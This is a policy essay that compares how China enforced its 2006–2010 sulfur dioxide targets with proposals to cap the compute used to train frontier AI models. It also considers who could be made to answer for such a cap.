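A company could train a model with 10^28 FLOP without breaking any of these laws, provided it met the duties they impose. The European figure is only a presumption, and a developer may argue that its model does not pose the serious risks the law is meant to address. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models by having companies adopt and publish safety frameworks. Each company writes its own framework, which sets out how it will manage the risks of its models.

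Fixed thresholds cover more models as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26. Lawmakers who want to focus on the most advanced models therefore have reason to raise a threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let a Commerce Department official do so by regulation, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), its sponsor. A limit would have to fall over time to hold back the same capabilities, so the process for updating a threshold would not suit a limit.

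### Proposals for real limits

Several groups have proposed caps on the compute developers may use. An early proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would limit each training run to 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which a finished system may run to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100 chips. The speed limit covers some of the computation used to run finished systems, which a limit on training misses.

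The draft by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task. Their agreement, which the United States and China would lead, has three levels:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers may train freely.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they need advance approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.
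- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is forbidden, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The ban starts at about a thousandth of the compute used to train today's largest models. Because many models above that level already exist, the draft sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. This makes it harder to build on a powerful model that anyone can download. But the draft applies both limits to each run, and its definition of a training run includes no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. It relies on the inspectors to notice a developer who splits training into several runs.

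The hundredfold gap between training that needs no approval and training that is banned would not last either. If the compute needed to match a given model fell by a factor of 3 a year, then after about four years a developer could match the weakest of the banned models with a run that needed no approval. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, though they call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". China's sulfur program had no comparable restriction. The government wanted engineers to find cheaper ways to remove sulfur, and their success made the target easier to meet.

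American lawmakers have begun to consider looser limits. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the discussion draft that followed. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one such input, so the draft would allow a compute limit, but it does not require one or specify a figure. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

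Some newer proposals limit how a company divides its computing rather than the size of any training run. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute for serving customers and 25% for safety research they publish. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies log the hours their chips spend on each activity and report the share that goes to making AI more capable. In their summary of the plan, they roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

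Measured this way, compute is more like sulfur dioxide, because chip-hours add up across all of a company's work. Dividing a run into parts doesn't lower the total, which also includes reinforcement learning and small experiments. A slight excess matters less too, because no single run decides the outcome. But someone has to judge which work makes AI more capable, and Dean and Larsen admit that this is hard to define crisply. The limit also applies to a share of compute rather than an amount, so a company that doubled its chips could double its research and still comply.

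On December 8, 2026, the California senator Josh Becker introduced such a rule, SB 27, which would cap the share of compute that the largest developers spend on frontier research and development. The bill leaves the percentage blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsoring organizations, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* but find two weaknesses in how it counts compute. Each developer could choose how to measure operations, and would naturally pick the method that gave the lowest share. Work on models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would also be exempt. A separate provision would make companies wait before using a new model in their own research. Lifland and colleagues think a new model below 10^25 FLOP can probably already beat the older, larger models that companies could use in the meantime. If so, algorithmic progress has weakened the exemption's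 cutoff before the bill has had a vote.

Limits on inputs share another weakness. In the economic model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), rules that fix how companies divide their compute determine when new capabilities arrive, but not how dangerous they will be. The danger depends on how much safety research achieves in the time gained. China's sulfur target, by contrast, limited the pollution itself and let the provinces decide how to meet it.

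### The dispute over compute as a measure

Heim and Koessler defend counting compute mainly because the alternatives are harder to use. A developer can calculate compute before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. A cloud company can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs. With a given set of methods, a developer that cuts its compute gets a less capable model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* likewise treats compute as a good tool for regulating the most advanced models, but accepts that progress in hardware and software will weaken many such rules over time.

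Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker asks whether bigger models are always better and whether any particular amount of compute marks a change in risk. The essay calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Cohere's companion paper for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*, recommends thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting FLOP, and other ways of choosing which models to examine.

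Heim and Koessler concede much of this. Compute predicts how well a model fits its data, which predicts what it can do, which predicts how dangerous it is, but each of these relationships is loose. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They answer that a threshold only has to pick out models for a closer look, and that its link with risk will weaken gradually enough for regulators to adjust. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, adds that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. DeepSeek's success with far less compute is some evidence against treating that as a rule.

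*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes requiring companies to register large models from restricting how they deploy them. Registration is a small burden even if the model proves harmless, so a crude measure is enough. For deployment restrictions, regulators need to weigh the drawbacks and benefits carefully and use criteria they can change. The paper does not discuss compute limits, but its reasoning applies even more strongly to a ban on training.

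The replies to Hooker are convincing for thresholds but much less so for limits. If a threshold is wrong, a company fills in unnecessary forms or a regulator overlooks a model. If a limit is too low, it forbids useful and harmless work, and if too high, it allows the model it was meant to prevent. Heim and Koessler themselves say that compute alone should generally not decide which safety measures a developer must take, and that any precautions based on it should be removable if they prove unnecessary.

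Scher and colleagues would also rather limit capabilities than compute, but they settle for compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. They set the limit low because they think a mistake could lead to human extinction. Readers who share that fear may accept a crude measure that also forbids useful work, but those who consider the danger remote have little reason to.

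A regulator could also count compute but use capability tests to decide when to change the limit. Lifland and colleagues propose something similar for their minimum shares in *How to pace the US frontier*. This would at least replace guesses about the pace of algorithmic progress with evidence, though the evidence would come only after someone had trained the models. The regulator would also have to act fast, whereas China set its sulfur target once and could leave it alone for five years. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body change a limit immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days. The change then lapses unless the United States and China both agree to keep it.

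## Making Chinese officials answer for the sulfur target

China's sulfur target covered the whole country, but no single official controlled national emissions. Beijing therefore divided the cut among the provinces, which divided their shares among cities and companies, and a particular leader at each level had to answer for the result. A leader who missed the target could lose a promotion or even a job, though there is little evidence on how often that happened. Pressure to meet the plan's targets also led some officials to cut off electricity to homes and hospitals.

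### Setting the national goal

The environmental agency had wanted only to hold emissions flat, but the party leadership overruled it. The 10% figure had some scientific basis. Chinese planners start from an "environmental capacity", the maximum amount of a pollutant that an area can emit while still meeting a minimum environmental standard. For the 10th Plan, they aimed to cut SO2 emissions to 12 million tons a year by 2020, a level based on the national standard for SO2 in the air. By 2005, that goal would have required cutting emissions by more than half in 15 years. For the 11th Plan, researchers instead calculated the capacity from acid rain and arrived at 17.3 million tons. Planners then adopted a long-term goal of 18 million.

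Both long-term goals implied cutting emissions by 2 to 2.5 million tons every five years, and a 10% cut from the 2005 level came to about 2.5 million tons. Xu suspects that officials worked backward from current emissions and picked the research to match.

The target's rank in the cadre evaluation system mattered more than its exact size. Leaders' yearly grades in this system affect their bonuses, transfers and promotions. Wang describes three ranks of target: soft, hard and veto. Soft targets are optional guidance for local leaders, hard targets are mandatory, and good results elsewhere cannot make up for missing a veto target. Economic growth had long been a hard target, but environmental targets were soft until 2006.

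The 11th Plan raised a few environmental goals to high priority. Half of its eight binding targets concerned the environment or energy. The most prominent were the 10% cuts in SO2 and chemical oxygen demand and a 20% cut in energy intensity, the energy China used per unit of economic output.

### Dividing the cut among the provinces

In August 2006 the State Council gave each province a limit on its SO2 emissions for 2010. Together the limits came to 22.47 million tons, a cut of 11.9% rather than the national target of 10%, because the central government held back 0.47 million tons for an experiment in emissions trading.

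The government listed the factors it had considered, such as air quality, current emissions, wealth and the ability to cut, but published no formula. Xu tried to reconstruct one from the results in 27 provinces:

cut in % ≈ 1.34 × D + 0.047 × E + 1.27 × G

D is the SO2 emitted outside the power sector, in tons per square kilometer. E is the province's total emissions in 2005, in units of 10,000 tons, and G is its economic output per person, in units of 10,000 yuan. For an average province, the three terms were about 4, 4.3 and 2 percentage points, which made a total cut of roughly 10%. An extra 500,000 tons of emissions added about 2.4 points to a province's cut, and an extra 10,000 yuan per person added about 1.3.

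Provincial leaders bargained with the environmental agency over their targets, so the formula describes the targets they agreed on, not a rule used to set them. Xu reports that it explains over 93% of the variation in the targets, but that figure is inflated because the formula has no constant term. A version with a constant term and many more factors explained 76%. The effect of wealth disappears in some versions.

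Several factors made no clear difference to a province's target, including how dirty the air was in its capital and how much SO2 it emitted per person. Provinces that had badly missed their targets under the 10th Plan did not get harder ones, and provinces that had cleaned up early did not get easier ones. Xu finds this reasonable, because local leaders often change posts every five years and a tougher target would have punished the successor.

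Beijing was deliberately lenient toward the poorer western provinces. A senior researcher described this to Wang as "common, but differentiated, responsibilities", a phrase from climate treaties. The environmental agency's guidance also allowed power plants in the northwest and southwest to emit more SO2 than plants in the east. But the same researcher and another interviewee complained that the allocation was "unscientific" because they were concerned that political influence had often shaped it.

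Even a lenient target could be hard to meet in a growing economy. Wang gives the example of a place that emits 100 tons a year and must get down to 90. If new factories and power plants add 10 tons, it has to eliminate 20. Likewise, a province with a target of zero reduction still had to offset any emissions added by growth.

The coal province of Shanxi shows how large this effect could be. It had to cut its emissions from 1.52 million tons in 2005 to 1.30 million in 2010, a fall of 0.22 million. *Air pollution reduction during China's 11th Five-Year Plan period* estimates that without further pollution control, Shanxi would have emitted about 2.32 million tons in 2010. The province therefore had to avoid about 1.02 million tons to meet its target, more than four times the nominal cut. This estimate depends heavily on the coal's sulfur content. With the lowest sulfur content the paper considers,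 the amount to avoid was about twice the nominal cut.

### Passing targets down to cities and companies

Provinces were largely free to divide their targets as they liked. Xu compared four of them:

| Province | Provincial target | How the province divided it among its cities |
|---|---|---|
| Hebei | 15% cut | Almost equally, with cuts of 14.1% to 15.8% |
| Guangdong | 15% cut | The three largest emitters had to cut by 46% between them; the other 18 cities could emit 23% more |
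| Jiangsu | 18% cut | Cuts of 2.6% to 53.6%, larger for big emitters and smaller for rich cities |
| Shanxi | 14% cut | Cuts of 8.5% to 17.8%, larger for big emitters |

Jiangsu reversed the national practice of asking more of richer places. Xu suggests the province may have wanted to protect growth and tax revenue in its most promising cities.

The environmental agency gave provinces more detailed guidance on power plants. Each plant was to receive an allowance based on the electricity it generated, with tighter allowances for newer plants and those in richer regions. State-owned companies received their own targets. The power company whose environmental director spoke to Wang had to meet targets for scrubbers and for the amount and quality of its coal.

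### Contracts and penalties

Chinese officials had tried before to include environmental performance in leaders' evaluations. In 1997 Guangdong began grading its mayors on pollution, and the leader of a city that failed three years in a row could not be promoted for five years, but growth still counted for more. In 2004 two national agencies began work on "green GDP", which would have subtracted environmental damage from the growth figures used to judge local leaders. They published one national estimate in 2006, then withheld a second report that ranked the provinces. Sources in the environmental agency blamed fierce resistance from local governments.

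Under the 11th Plan, local leaders kept their growth targets and gained a few environmental ones. But the plan shifted responsibility for meeting the environmental targets from the environmental bureaus to the governors, mayors and county heads who controlled them. Deputy governors, rather than the heads of environmental bureaus, signed the provinces' pollution contracts with the central government. Each level of the party picks the leaders of the level below, so those who judged the results also had power over the signers' careers.

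Liu, Zhang and Bi (2012), in *Reforming China's multi-level environmental governance*, credit this shift in responsibility for the plan's success in reducing pollution. An environmental bureau could inspect a factory, but it had no say over how much coal a province burned or which industries a mayor tried to attract. Officials told Wang that once their leaders had to meet the targets, local planning, construction and land bureaus that had ignored them began to cooperate.

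To pass its evaluation, a province had to do more than report a low enough figure. Xu lists three requirements:

- It had to meet its emissions target and the standards for environmental quality.
- It had to set up working systems for assigning targets, monitoring pollution and grading results.
- It had to carry out specific measures, such as running pollution controls and closing inefficient factories.

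Failing any one of these meant failing overall, and a province got no extra credit for cutting more than it had to.

A leader who missed the SO2 target failed the whole evaluation, was no longer considered suitable for promotion and risked a move to a less important post. Beijing could also block large construction projects in the leader's area, since these needed the environmental agency's approval. In early 2007 the agency stopped approving projects in four cities and by four power companies for three months. In 2008 it made this a standard penalty for missing the target, lasting one, three or six months, or longer if nothing improved. Capital investment equaled about 56% of China's economic output in 2007, so a halt in approvals could cause a leader to miss the growth target as well.

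These career penalties did not apply to the heads of private companies, who are not cadres, but local governments could pressure them in other ways. One official told Wang that every company has "original sin", meaning an existing violation that the government can use against it when necessary.

### Hebei's "Double Thirties" program

Hebei, the industrial province that surrounds Beijing, went further than the national rules required. At the end of 2007 its party secretary, Zhang Yunchuan, announced that the province would concentrate on 30 counties and 30 heavily polluting companies, which together produced 65% of Hebei's SO2 and 55% of its chemical oxygen demand. Hebei had given all its cities nearly the same target, but this program put pressure where most of the pollution was.

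In early 2008 the leaders of the 30 counties and the legal representatives of the 30 companies signed agreements at a special meeting of the provincial legislature. They promised to meet their pollution and energy targets within three years. Wang lists the penalties for failure:

| Who missed the target | Penalty |
|---|---|
| County leader | Admit responsibility and resign |
| Head of a state-owned company | Dismissal |
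| Private company | Stop production until it had corrected its violations |

Inspectors visited every month, and counties and companies reported on their progress every six months. The ten counties and ten companies with the heaviest burdens also met every quarter. Other departments added penalties. The land bureau would suspend land-use approvals for any county or company that fell short, and the finance bureau would stop paying for new projects in counties that refused to cooperate.

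The province also offered 10.2 million yuan in subsidies for saving resources, 15 million for pollution control and 12 million for monitoring equipment in the counties. This averages about 620,000 yuan for each of the 60 participants, far less than a scrubber for a large power plant costs.

Hebei reported that the participants met their targets quickly and started many investment projects. Wang's account relies on provincial documents and state media, and mentions no county leader who resigned or company head who lost a job. The threats are clear, but we can't tell from the program whether officials would have carried them out.

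### How often officials were punished

None of the studies described here gives a national count of officials punished or passed over for promotion because of the sulfur target. The best figures come from Shanxi, where Zhang and colleagues report that the province punished 80 officials under its appraisal rules during the plan and barred 72 institutions and individuals from competing for rewards. It also paid more than 80 million yuan in rewards to successful cities and counties. In 15 of its 119 counties, the authorities restricted approvals for new projects.

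These figures show that Shanxi used its penalties, but not how severe they were. The study does not report how senior the 80 officials were, what they had done or whether any lost a post. Many of the punishments may have been mild. Under rules that Shanxi issued in December 2008, the city and the ten counties with the worst air received only public criticism in the first year, and their leaders lost the chance of a reward. A second bad year brought a reprimand and a third brought formal sanctions, which few leaders could have faced before the plan ended in 2010.

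Xie Zhenhua, the head of the national environmental agency, is the most senior official Xu names as losing a job over pollution. But he had to resign in 2005, before the plan began, and the cause was a chemical accident that seriously polluted the Songhua River, not a missed target.

Some leaders may have escaped punishment through influence. One of Wang's interviewees said that powerful provincial officials pressured the environmental ministry staff who decided whether a province had met its target. The officials would say of their own leader, "He must pass and needs to be close to the front," and threaten to go to the staff member's boss.

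If few officials were punished, the reason could be that leaders believed the threat and met their targets. Shen's finding that city leaders enforced the rules more steadily under the 11th Plan is some evidence for this. But superiors could also have quietly let their subordinates pass, and the available evidence does not show which happened more often.

The record of suspended projects is better. Besides the cases in 2007 and in Shanxi, Wang reports suspensions against 12 cities that had failed to run their sewage plants properly and against six large state-owned groups. Beijing seems to have been more willing to punish places and companies than individual leaders, at least in public.

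### The power cuts of 2010 and other distortions

In a national teleconference in May 2010, when China was behind schedule on its energy target, Premier Wen Jiabao told local governments to close outdated plants with an "iron fist". He warned that leaders who missed their targets could lose their posts.

Many local governments reduced energy use more quickly by turning off the electricity. Anping County in Hebei cut off homes, schools and hospitals as well as factories. State media reported forced cuts in many other places, including parts of Henan, Zhejiang and Shandong. One newspaper reported that the city of Wenzhou had power for one day and then none for four.

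These cuts also helped with the sulfur target on paper. But so many businesses bought diesel for their own generators that the fuel ran short, and the official SO2 statistics did not include these dirtier generators. A county could therefore report lower emissions while its air got worse.

In September 2010 the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency in charge of the energy target, told local governments to meet their targets through steady work rather than "sudden actions", and not to cut off homes, heating or public services. But the diesel shortage was still in the news in November, and in January 2011 a newspaper reported that Linzhou, a city in Henan, had turned off its heating for the rest of the winter after missing its pollution targets. In March 2011 the commission's head, Zhang Ping, apologized publicly for not giving local governments proper guidance.

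The energy and sulfur targets could also conflict, because scrubbers use electricity. A provincial environmental official told Wang about a power plant that secretly switched off its scrubber to save energy and money. Before the environmental bureau could act, the bureau in charge of energy efficiency publicly commended the plant for using energy so well. Neither bureau was responsible for both targets, and the plant was never punished.

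Local governments also had more reason to build equipment than to use it, because inspectors gave credit mainly for what had been installed. In 2010 Hebei inspected 61 sewage plants and found some running at only 60–75% of capacity because the pipes meant to feed them were unfinished. Wang also describes opportunities for corruption, since some local governments reportedly invested in companies that brokered pollution-control equipment and so profited from the installations they ordered.

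The same system had led some local officials to force women to have abortions or be sterilized, because birth control was a veto target. The sulfur target caused much milder distortions, but they had a similar cause. Superiors set a number, attached heavy penalties to missing it, and left the methods to local officials who had little to fear from the residents they harmed.

### Critical and favorable views of the system

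Wang accepts that the targets changed how officials behaved. Interviewees in government and business believed that pollution was falling, and one provincial official said that leaders "now care about the environment". But Wang considers the distortions a natural result of strict targets with heavy penalties. Wang doubts that more inspections from above would fix them, because the inspectors belong to the same hierarchy and the environmental ministry would suffer if the country missed its target. Wang would instead give the public more power to expose failures, through published data, complaints and lawsuits.

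Xu is more favorable, and calls the Chinese approach "goal-centered governance". The central government sets a goal and lets local governments decide how to meet it, tolerating bad policies and patchy enforcement as long as they succeed. The United States, by contrast, relies on detailed rules that apply whoever is in office. Xu argues that individual failures matter less than the overall result, because a sound strategy can survive many mistakes in carrying it out. The later fall in SO2 partly supports this argument. The argument is weaker for the power cuts, because officials met their target in a way that defeated its purpose.

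Liu and colleagues take a position between the two. They credit the responsibility system with reducing pollution, but argue that centralized planning handles complex environmental problems poorly, and propose more local planning and public involvement. Zhang and colleagues call linking the targets to officials' careers effective "at least in the short term", but suggest that the rush to meet the targets may have led to poorer solutions in the long run.

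The system may have succeeded partly because it set targets that local leaders could benefit from meeting. Building scrubbers and sewage plants brought investment and raised growth figures. Closing an old factory could free valuable land or remove a competitor of a more powerful company. Wang cites research by Genia Kostka and William Hobbs, who found that officials in one province met energy targets by tying them to the interests of influential local businesses. If this was common, leaders complied only partly out of fear for their careers, and the same penalties would probably have achieved less with a target that offered them nothing in return.

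## Making someone answer for a compute limit

The Chinese state owned almost all of the country's coal-fired power plants, so it could fire a manager who left a scrubber switched off. Private companies train most of the leading AI models, and governments can't normally fire the people who run those companies, though they can apply pressure in other ways. In June 2026, for example, the United States got Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours. A bigger obstacle than private ownership is that governments now want more AI, whereas the Chinese government had its own reasons to cut sulfur dioxide.

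### State ownership and plant managers

Switching off a scrubber raised a plant's profit, which could help its manager's salary and career. But under rules issued in 2007, managers caught cheating could lose their jobs. One interviewee told Xu that managers had little reason to risk that to save the plant money: "Anyway, the money is not theirs, but the positions are."

Xu visited one plant that was so profitable that it would have gained by generating electricity with a broken scrubber, even if inspectors were certain to find out. The plant still kept one of its generating systems shut for several weeks because the scrubber was out of order. Xu suggests that personal penalties on the managers may explain this. The managers may also have been protecting the plant's emission quota, which running without a scrubber could quickly use up.

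State ownership cannot by itself explain the success of the 11th Plan, because the state also owned the plants under the 10th, when emissions rose by more than a quarter. State ownership also did not prevent cheating. Regulators penalized seven coal plants in 2008 and five in 2009 for cheating or leaving scrubbers off, and most of these were probably state-owned. Private companies were also within the government's reach, since Hebei could order them to stop production.

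Threats to careers were useful partly because a fine on a state-owned plant cost its manager little. Fines may work better on a founder who owns much of a private AI company, because the founder loses money when the company does. Such a founder is also much harder to remove than a plant manager.

### Who controls a training run

A Chinese provincial governor answered for all of the province's SO2 emissions and had power over many of the polluters. Nobody in the AI industry has a comparable position. Responsibility for a compute limit could fall on any of five parties, each of which controls part of what a large training run needs.

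| Who | Controls | Knows | Could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Whether a run goes ahead | What the staff report | The job, or liberty if the law punishes false statements |
| Developer | The size and number of runs | All the compute used, including on earlier models | Income from the model, or permission to train more |
| Data center operator | Buildings, power and machines | How many chips are running, and when | Permission to operate |
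| Cloud provider | Customers' access to rented chips | How much computing each customer used | Customers, or permission to serve them |
| Chip maker | The design and sale of chips | The first buyer | Permission to export |

The developer is the natural party to hold responsible, because only the developer knows how its runs fit together, but someone within the company has to answer for the figures. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer whose duties include approving decisions to train models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no such post at the other companies it assessed, and reported that it was unclear whether Anthropic's officer helps make these decisions or checks them independently. If only this officer answered for a compute limit, the chief executive could push for a larger run and let a subordinate take the blame. China avoided a similar problem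 by having deputy governors sign the pollution contracts.

A data center operator can count running chips without knowing what the chips are computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes that operators account for enough of their chips' time to show that too little was left for a forbidden training run. This check is less independent when the developer owns the data center.

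Cloud providers come closest to the governor's position. A provider rents chips to many developers and can suspend any of them, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes as already common practice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers report each customer's total FLOP twice a year to the US government or accredited auditors, with billing and usage records as evidence. The proposal is for export controls, but the same reports could support a compute limit. Customers could evade a limit by splitting their work among several providers, so the providers would have to share information. A customer could also move to a provider in a less strict country or buy its own chips.

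Some providers also profit from the companies they would have to police. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing, so its position resembles that of a mayor whose growth figures depend on a polluting factory. Yet a report by Amazon researchers led to the government's action against Anthropic in June 2026. It is unclear whether Amazon volunteered the report. A spokesperson told Fox Business only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks.

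There are few chip makers, so they are easy to supervise, but they have little control over a chip once they have sold it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require them to build chips that can connect only in limited numbers. It notes that a developer could divide a large run into smaller tasks that each stayed within the limit, so someone would still have to track total computing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on chips scattered across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. That paper also describes chips that would slow down or stop unless someone renewed their license, which would give a chip maker or a government lasting control over them.

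No party in the table has both the knowledge and the independence that enforcement requires. It would probably work best to hold the developer responsible for staying within the limit and the cloud provider or data center operator separately responsible for keeping accurate records. Neither could then hide a violation without the other's help, unless they are the same company.

### Signatures, licenses and liability

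American law already makes individuals answer for SO2 from privately owned power plants. Under the Acid Rain Program, which caps these emissions, each plant has a "designated representative" who signs all its submissions. The eCFR's *§ 72.21 Submissions* requires this person to certify "under penalty of law" that they have personally examined the information and questioned the people responsible for it. False statements are punishable by a fine or prison. A similar law, FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, allows up to 20 years in prison for an executive who willfully certifies a financial report knowing that it breaks the rules.

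An AI company's chief executive could likewise certify the total compute behind each model, including any earlier model it was built on, which would make it risky not to ask questions. But these laws punish lying, whereas a Chinese governor could be penalized for missing the target even after reporting the miss honestly. A compute limit would need a separate penalty for exceeding it, or an executive could truthfully certify a violation and keep the model.

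Licensing could give a regulator something like Beijing's power over plant managers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses both reactors and the people who operate them, so it can bar someone from operating a reactor that the agency does not own. An AI regulator could license whoever is in charge of large training runs and revoke the license after a violation. In the United States, this would probably require a new law.

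Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary alternative in which private bodies overseen by the government would certify developers. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This may be a good way to spread safety standards, but it is poorly suited to a compute limit, because a developer that planned to exceed the limit could choose not to join.

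Liability makes a company pay for the damage it causes. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues for broader duties of care for developers of the most advanced models, drawing on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. It argues that these duties would also benefit responsible developers, because good records of how they managed risks would reduce their exposure to lawsuits. International nuclear conventions go further by making a plant's operator liable for an accident without proof of fault, which settles in advance who must answer for it.

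However, exceeding a compute limit doesn't in itself injure anyone, so there may be no one with grounds to sue until the model does harm. Supporters of limits also fear disasters too large for any company to pay for. Liability could still make developers more careful, but it cannot replace a penalty for exceeding the limit.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defense. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying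 Fable 5* (2026).

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the Commerce Department probably used an "is informed" letter, which lets it immediately require a company to get an export license without consulting the public first. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The legal basis was plausible but uncertain. Export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But people who use a model online never receive the model itself, and the rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet.

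The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could let the model work as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique involved only routine defensive work and that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models and computing power to run their own tests.

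On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it reportedly received approval for a broad release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Conner for the Center for American Progress, argues that a supposedly voluntary program now works like licensing, although the president's executive order of June 2 had ruled out mandatory licenses. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*, Conner (2026) notes that the government has not published its framework, so it is unclear which models it covers.

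A government therefore does not need to own an AI company to make it obey, but the order is only a partial precedent for a compute limit, because it restricted access to a finished model and a compute limit has to stop a training run before the model exists. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, warns that companies' best models are ones they have just finished training and not yet disclosed. Export rules would also be a poor way to stop American staff from training a model in the United States, because the rules apply to foreigners.

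The order also lacked a clear standard. Chinese governors knew their sulfur targets years in advance, but Anthropic had no published rule to follow. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could use the discretion this leaves them to reward friends and punish critics, especially since the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. A published limit in FLOP would at least let developers know whether they were complying and make unequal treatment easier to spot.

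Foreign competition weakens this kind of pressure. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) points out that the voluntary framework does not apply to Chinese developers.

### Private developers and local governments in China

Beijing could not dismiss the heads of China's leading AI developers as easily as it could dismiss a power plant manager. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is a publicly traded company, and Moonshot AI is a startup. DeepSeek took money from outside investors for the first time in 2026. 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) reports, citing The Information, that state investors provided 2% of DeepSeek's first funding round and 27% of its second, or about 19% of the total.

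Those are shares of the money raised. At the valuations reported for the two rounds, state investors would own only about 5% of DeepSeek. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (Liu Xiaojie, 2026) describes company records showing that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, still controls the company. The new investors hold their stakes through a partnership, and Liang owns 99% of the firm that manages it.

The party has other ways to influence a founder. DeepSeek is reportedly preparing to sell shares on the Shanghai stock exchange, which would require regulators' consent. In 2020, regulators halted the stock market debut of the financial company Ant Group soon after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized them. The official who told Wang that every company had some violation the government could use was describing a similar power.

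Local governments might be harder to win over. A scrubber helped a mayor meet both growth and pollution targets, whereas a data center brings investment but adds to the computing that the limit is meant to restrict. In 2022 the central government launched a program to build more data centers in the country's west, which gives poorer regions another reason to compete for them.

None of the studies described here measures how much a data center helps a local leader's evaluation. A compute limit would also conflict only partly with a leader's interest in hosting data centers, because a city could host ones that run finished models and never train large ones. But a mayor would have little reason to check how the chips were used unless superiors made it part of the mayor's evaluation.

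### Why governments would want a limit

Wang argues that Beijing raised the rank of its environmental targets mainly to protect the party's hold on power, which depended on economic growth and social stability, and pollution threatened both. The World Bank put the cost of environmental damage at 8% of China's economic output, and a Chinese Academy of Sciences study put it at 15%. Official statistics recorded about 51,000 pollution disputes in 2005. That year's chemical accident on the Songhua River also caused a diplomatic conflict with Russia.

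Scrubbers let China generate more electricity while emitting less SO2. A compute limit has no equivalent, because it works by holding back the capability that governments want. In 2026 President Trump delayed an executive order to set up a voluntary reporting system, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). His administration also promotes sales of American AI abroad. An industry source told Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that foreign customers would hesitate to buy models that Washington might switch off.

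A severe accident or a shared fear could change these priorities. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. American AI policy changed quickly in 2026 without a disaster of that kind. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* traces the shift to an earlier version of Mythos, which had exposed tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also says the administration changed course after starting out as an "AI booster".

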